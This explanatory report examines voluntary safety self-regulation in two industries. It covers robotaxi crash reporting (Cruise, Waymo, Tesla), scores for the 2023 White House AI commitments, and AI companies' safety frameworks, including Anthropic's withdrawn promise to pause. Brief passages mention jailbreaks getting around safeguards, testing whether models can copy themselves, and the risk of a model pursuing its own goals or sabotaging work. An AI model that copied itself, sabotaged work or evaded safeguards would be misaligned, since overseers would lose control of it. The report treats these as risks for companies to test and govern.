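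Writing a self-assessment may still help a company, because its engineers have to explain their approach to each of the 12 areas. But a company can describe a careful process without disclosing how often its cars crash. Uber published an assessment within a year of Herzberg's death, and General Motors (GM) published one for the cars of its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise. Readers could not have used the index to tell which companies would be safe.

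### Crash reports that companies must file

In 2020 NHTSA was still considering both voluntary disclosure and compulsory reporting. In June 2021 it issued a standing general order that requires named companies to report sufficiently serious crashes if either of two kinds of technology was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The first, an automated driving system, does all the driving in at least some conditions. The second, a "Level 2" driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road.

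NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report. The voluntary self-assessments had no penalties, but a company that reports a crash late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

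NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the 2025 version relaxed it. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The agency also added a $1,000 damage threshold for many minor crashes of automated vehicles and stopped requiring makers of Level 2 systems to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Five days is probably soon enough for investigators in most cases. The towing change is harder to defend, because a crash that disables a car can be serious even if no airbag inflates.

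The first data, released in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. They had also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, 62 of them Waymo's. These counts did not show that Teslas or Waymos were more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

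The reports are more useful for finding particular defects. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, after four crashes in glare, fog or dust were reported under the order. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Tesla had little reason to disclose this pattern voluntarily.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb to get out of traffic. She was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the first car fled.

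Senior staff at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company's statements to the press described the other car and the robotaxi's braking but did not mention the dragging. Cruise met officials from several agencies that day and played them a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the robotaxi first stopped, which Cruise disputed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

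Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that staff had intended to play the whole video and let officials judge it for themselves, that poor internet connections had interfered with some of the showings, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. This account of the meetings is plausible, though Cruise was paying the firm. Bad connections cannot explain why the written crash report that Cruise filed with NHTSA also left out the dragging.

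On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission stopped the company's passenger service. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a crowded market.

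Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, since it could not carry passengers in its main market while a competitor could. The episode may not have been GM's only reason for giving up, because Cruise was already losing a great deal of money before the collision. But a regulator did impose a penalty large enough to matter, and did so within about three weeks of the collision. The compulsory report was also important, because prosecutors could bring a charge over a specific false statement in it.

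### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, which operated in San Francisco under the same regulators, has the industry's best evidence of safety. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with or without passengers, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

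| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury where vehicles collided at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury where one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

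The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The 95% figure is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The result has been steady as the mileage has grown. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, according to Hawkins in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, and 94% at more than 220 million, according to Quartz (2026).

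Waymo bases its benchmark for human drivers on police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. City centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It then raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of these to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. In September Waymo called its data "unequivocal" evidence that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which is too confident for an estimate that depends on this correction.

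Even so, no reasonable choice of correction would make the benefit disappear. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are. The reduction in injury crashes is also large in each of the five cities, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate differs little between cities.

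Waymo's employees did most of this research, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Insurance claims offer a partial check. In a joint study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. Claims depend largely on who was to blame, so they measure something slightly different from crash counts, but the two methods give consistent results.

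Analysts cited by Quartz point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so the comparison does not show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo acknowledges this and says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It is also too early to compare deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate only about three people would have died over the whole distance Waymo has driven.

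Waymo's safety results combine crash counts from reports that NHTSA's order requires it to file with mileage that it publishes voluntarily. Waymo describes the results as data it is "voluntarily sharing", but that is true only of the mileage. Waymo deserves credit for publishing the mileage, because nobody could calculate a crash rate without it, but a company with a poor record would have good reason to withhold its own.

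### Recalls for things that are not crashes

Crash statistics don't include dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the incidents NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

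Roadworks have caused similar trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled robotaxis in June 2026 after some had driven past signs closing the ramps. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight further incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November that year and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a robotaxi tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

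On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order covered only California, but Waymo then left freeways in every other market, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo later issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one over closed lanes and the other because the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November it still had no remedy for one of the two problems.

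The crash record already includes any injuries these failures caused on city streets, so they don't invalidate it. But Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so its 95% figure doesn't measure the risk to freeway workers that concerns the DMV. Reports under NHTSA's order add little information about that risk, because a car that drives through a construction site without touching anything has not had a reportable crash.

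### Tesla tells the public less

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, which made it the kind of company whose safety self-assessments NHTSA invited in 2017, but the agency's index still has none from Tesla. Tesla must report crashes, but the reporting order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the system version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. In its reports on 2025 robotaxi crashes, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts, while Waymo generally let the public read its own.

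A reader can therefore learn that a Tesla robotaxi hit something, but not whether the software was at fault. Tesla may legitimately want to protect trade secrets, but a competitor would probably learn little from a paragraph about a collision in a car park. NHTSA can read the full reports, but in August 2025 it opened an inquiry because Tesla had filed some of them months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

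Tesla also publishes how far its cars travel between crashes when customers use Full Self-Driving. Drivers are supposed to supervise the system, so the figures measure both together and cannot show how the system would perform alone. Drivers do not always supervise it reliably. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports a call in September for NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems.

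### Federal rules in late 2026

The United States still has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. The US Department of Transportation promised the first ones in a national strategy published in September (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). NHTSA has begun trial tests at junctions, working with several companies it has not named.

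The agency is moving faster to remove rules that assume a human driver. In July it allowed Amazon's Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels into paid service over two years, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). It has also proposed changing six standards so that cars need no manual controls, and Morrison expects a final rule soon. A car without a driver has little need for a brake pedal, but if the agency removes the old rules before it introduces the new tests, companies will temporarily face fewer federal requirements than they do now.

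Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA asked Tesla for an explanation in September, the same week the car began carrying passengers in Austin. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, and there was no public news of the outcome by early December, according to 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). Meanwhile, Tesla extended the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

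### What made Waymo careful

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly give it some of the credit for Waymo's safety record. No federal rule set how safely the company's cars had to drive, and they drive far more safely than most people do. Waymo writes its own criteria for releasing new software, tests on closed courses first and enters new cities in stages. If an agency had set a performance standard in 2017, it might easily have chosen a worse test than the ones Waymo's engineers developed.

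The public promises explain much less. Waymo, Uber and GM all published self-assessments, but their records were very different. Waymo also had strong reasons to be careful apart from its promises. When a robotaxi injures someone, there is no driver to blame, so the victim will sue the operator, and Waymo's parent company can afford to pay. After October 2023, Waymo also had Cruise's example. In terms of the earlier inequality, a serious crash in a city full of cameras is almost certain to come to light, and the penalty may be losing the whole business.

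It is difficult to tell how much of this pressure came from permits and how much from liability. Waymo has large reductions in injury crashes in Phoenix (71%) and Austin (84%), although Arizona has always required much less of driverless cars than California does, and so did Texas until 2026. California's permits may still have contributed to these reductions, because Waymo uses essentially the same software everywhere, and precautions it took to satisfy California would also protect people in Phoenix. The freeway ban, for example, was ordered by one state but took the cars off freeways in all of them.

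Permits have a clearer effect once something has gone wrong. Waymo's cars still drove into roadworks after the company's own recall in June. The DMV's ban has stopped this, though only by keeping the cars away from roadworks. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls compulsory reporting essential to NHTSA's work. It also makes Waymo's good safety results easier to believe, since the company would risk large penalties by hiding a crash. The reporting order would be more useful if NHTSA also required every robotaxi company to report its mileage. Waymo already publishes its own, so the extra work would fall mainly on companies whose crash rates outsiders cannot calculate.

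## The 2023 White House commitments, scored

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises about safety at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The Biden administration set up no way to monitor the promises and no penalty for breaking them, whereas NHTSA can fine a company for leaving something out of a crash report. Wang and colleagues later tried to assess from the companies' own publications how well all 16 had kept their promises.

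### Eight promises and how long they last

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the promises in a few pages. The companies agreed to have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks, and publish reports on each important new model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. They also promised to research risks to society, such as discrimination, and to develop AI systems that would help with problems like cancer and climate change.

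Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. The promise to protect them is among the more specific of the eight. It includes limiting access to people whose jobs require it and having a program to detect insider threats.

Most of the document lets each company decide how much to do. It doesn't say how many experts should test a model, how long they should have or how large the reward for reporting a flaw should be. In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Without that change, a company that trailed the leaders might never have released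 a model that those promises covered.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document doesn't specify whose regulations, so it is unclear whether a law in California or Europe would end them. It also doesn't tie the commitments to President Biden's term, and they did not lapse when he left office.

### Turning a vague promise into a score

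Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the document's wording. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. The researchers gathered the main documents themselves and used an AI search service to look for more. Two of them scored every company on every indicator, a total of 480 decisions, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

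In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", among other things, but the document doesn't explain what empowering a team would involve, so the researchers had to set their own test. A company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which was not enough. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, for building safety assessments into the steps before a launch and for authorising their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

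The same sentence commits companies to "protecting children", which the researchers scored more leniently. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta earned the point for working with two child protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another team could reasonably have withheld the point.

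The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of decisions, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. If two researchers with a written rubric often disagreed about whether a company had kept its commitments, the public had little chance of judging this for themselves.

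The table shows how two companies earned their totals.

| Commitment | Anthropic | Adobe | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 64% |
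| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 35% |
| Total | 24 of 30 (80%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 53% |

The scoring could be strict. Anthropic lost a point for model weights because its safety policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that the company restricted access to the weights. But it got all four points for marking AI-generated content by default, because it made no models that produced images or sound.

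### What the companies had published

OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The study's abstract reports an average of 52% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero on weights. In the detailed scores, the averages are 53% and 23%, and ten companies score zero. Most of the difference seems to come from Palantir, which is counted as a zero on weights in the abstract but has full marks in the detailed scores. In both versions, protecting weights was the commitment with the least public evidence.

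The highest average, for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. Excluding those default points and the corresponding indicators lowers the overall average to 50%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84% on this measure, and Apple was the only one of them to score zero.

The scoring of rewards for reporting flaws was arguably too harsh. The White House document asks companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, *or* to include those systems in an existing bounty program. Wang and colleagues treated these as two indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks. Adobe had extended its existing program to its image generator, Firefly, which looks like full compliance with the promise as written. Giving full marks for either would raise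 the average from 34% to 50%.

Companies were much more willing to publish good news about their models. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations. Describing a model's abilities is also advertising, so a company would do it without having made a commitment.

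Every company also earned the point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models for testing. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### Early and late signatories

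The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The July group had about two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had at least 15 months, so the extra time probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple's score, since Apple had only five months.

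Scores differed more sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six were also early signatories. Inflection, the only other early signatory, was not a member and scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company is limited evidence, but Inflection's score suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer of frontier models, with staff to write safety reports and a reputation to protect.

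Some of the commitments also suited large developers better. Protecting model weights matters little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Meta and Stability AI had published the weights of leading models for anyone to download, so keeping those weights secret mattered only before release. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

### Publishing evidence and keeping a promise

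Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies did not commit to showing the public what they were doing, so a low score does not necessarily mean a company broke a promise. Adobe, for example, red-teamed Firefly internally but got no point because it was unclear which risks the testing covered.

Secrecy about model-weight security is easier to defend, since the details would help thieves. But a company can disclose that it has a program to detect insider threats without explaining how the program works. At least one company met each of the three indicators for model weights, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

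The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, although it had reportedly compressed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Washington Post, as quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so the rushed testing could not affect the score. Testing this briefly may not have breached the commitment anyway, because the commitment sets no minimum amount of testing.

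In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, raised a similar problem with rewards for reporting flaws. He told Transformer that OpenAI's program excluded problems with the models themselves. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He thought even a program with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ran to the end of that year, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on that commitment.

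Companies responding to criticism have tended to defend a looser reading of what they promised. Under the commitments, red-teamers should consider whether a model can copy itself. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for this specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be a precursor. This is a reasonable partial answer, but a test for a precursor may miss self-copying itself. Meta also claimed that it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they took the promise to mean sharing more than was already public. Salesforce credited itself for a bounty program without specifying that the program covered AI.

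Anthropic published a page linking its practices to its commitments, and Wang and colleagues praise the page as an example for others. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 promises there, made over 16 months. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that in early 2025 the company deleted several of the White House promises from the page, including those on sharing information about risks and researching bias. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

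By August 2025 the page linked Anthropic's testing, information sharing and cybersecurity to pledges made through the G7 and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, instead of to the White House promises (Anthropic (2025)). Outsiders lost a convenient way to check whether Anthropic was keeping those promises, although removing them from a website doesn't release the company from them and Anthropic may not have changed its work.

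Researchers who grade companies' safety policies face the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that its scores may underrate companies that do more than they publish and overrate those that promise more than they do. It cites xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, as an example of a company that promised more than it did. xAI had promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, however, that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own test results.

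### A second measure of disclosure

Even an accurate record of what the companies did would not show that the promises caused it. Testing that would require scores from before July 2023 for both the signatories and similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues had neither. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they changed as a result.

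The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a longer record, though its first edition came out three months after the first companies signed. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many uses. The index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose, including what data they trained on, how much energy training took and how they test for risks. Two of the four people who scored the White House commitments also worked on the index, so it isn't a fully independent check.

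| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Share of companies asked that agreed to submit a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not asked |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

The averages are hard to compare. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, companies disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 items. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), introduced 55 new items, adapted 36 and kept nine unchanged. It also made several items stricter, so much of the fall may reflect a harder test.

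Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The fall in participation is harder to attribute to the new items. Of the companies that signed the White House commitments, Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in 2025, and Stability AI did not reply. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project.

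A company's rank depends heavily on what is scored. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but scored 35 on the 2025 index, which has many questions about training data and computing power. IBM scored 53% on the commitments and 95 on the index, the highest score in the index's history. OpenAI's low score does not show that it broke a promise, since the commitments did not include revealing training data.

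Where the two studies overlap, both show that companies prefer to publish good news. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests at the same time as the model. Amazon, Google and Meta were not among the four, although all three had earned the point Wang and colleagues gave for reporting safety evaluations. The White House document sets no deadline for these reports, so a company can publish one after people have begun using the model and still keep its promise.

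The index contains one encouraging result. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protected their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding information on other items. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement over the White House scores partly to the index itself, which led some companies to publish new information. A precise question from outsiders seems to have prompted more disclosure than the companies' original promise did, though disclosure doesn't show that the weights are any safer.

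Some of the zeros Wang and colleagues gave may be mistakes, because they worked from published documents, and a search of those can miss relevant disclosures. When Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores and invited corrections, the average rose by almost ten points, though some of the increase came from new disclosures rather than overlooked ones.

The 2025 index scored six companies that signed the White House commitments and seven that did not. The signatories averaged 48 and the others averaged 35, but without IBM the signatories' average falls to 38. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in many other ways and much of the index is unrelated to the commitments. It can't rule out an effect, but it gives little reason to think that signing made companies more open in general.

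Customers may matter more. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know how the developer made and tested it. AI21 Labs never signed the White House commitments, but its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, putting it ahead of all five signatories that appeared in every edition.

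## AI companies' safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Safety frameworks were meant to make companies hold back models they found dangerous, which none of the eight White House commitments required. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, two months after signing the commitments, and promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Later that year OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, but Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

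### How an if-then commitment works

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. A complete commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether the model has crossed it, the safeguards required if it has, and a pause if those safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Staff test each new model's knowledge of biology and look for evidence that it would help with practical work. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must apply a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous prompts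 and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to delay the model until the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic has found it hard to test whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help a real attacker. Laboratory studies with human volunteers might show this, but they take so long that the company has stronger models by the time the results arrive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold that requires them.

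This is fairly good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic says the requirement pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, and outsiders can check that the classifiers exist by trying to get past them. However, the company also says it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". It kept the promise when the costs were manageable, and it never had to invoke the pause clause.

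Under a 2024 revision of its safety framework, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so an unclear result led to more safeguards instead of fewer. That default is sensible when the safeguard is a classifier, but much harder to follow when the company must halt its main business if it can't put the safeguard in place.

### Twelve frameworks

In May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a meeting hosted by Britain and South Korea, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to define the point at which a model's risk would become intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. Most of the world's leading developers had promised, on paper, to pause, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself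 whether a model had crossed one.

Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. Researchers scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The frameworks' main weakness was vagueness. A reader often could not predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitment.

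Low marks are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries that have managed risk for decades. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative: a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors, without waiting for new research.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its preparations against losing control of highly capable AI, the danger for which a promise to pause would be most valuable. The institute's views may influence its choice of questions, but the two assessments agree that even the best companies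 need to improve a great deal. California, New York and the European Union now require some developers to publish frameworks, so regulators will have to interpret the same vague wording.

### The pause clause and its exceptions

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company, in bold type on the second page, "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that some employees firmly defended the commitment. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

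The commitment always had exceptions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version's exception was much easier to meet. Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

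By early 2026 Anthropic was also struggling to say whether its models had crossed a different threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but admitted that this judgment was "more subjective than we would like". It anyway published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

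Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a higher one. Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt the change, since a complete rewrite presumably takes longer than two weeks to prepare. Still, Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every developer, not just on itself. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

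Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help prevent such a situation. It hoped that evidence of a model reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act together. But the test results were ambiguous, which made them weak evidence, and the US government had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety.

Some of the safeguards needed for future models may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has defined a top security level for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers. It considers that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

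Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could lead to enormous expense or a pause, so staff would be tempted to interpret unclear tests favourably. The same incentive exists in any framework where a company judges its own test results, so his argument could equally support having someone else judge them.

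### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better, and it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect the weights of more capable models against hostile states. Version 3.0 made that protection a recommendation for the industry.

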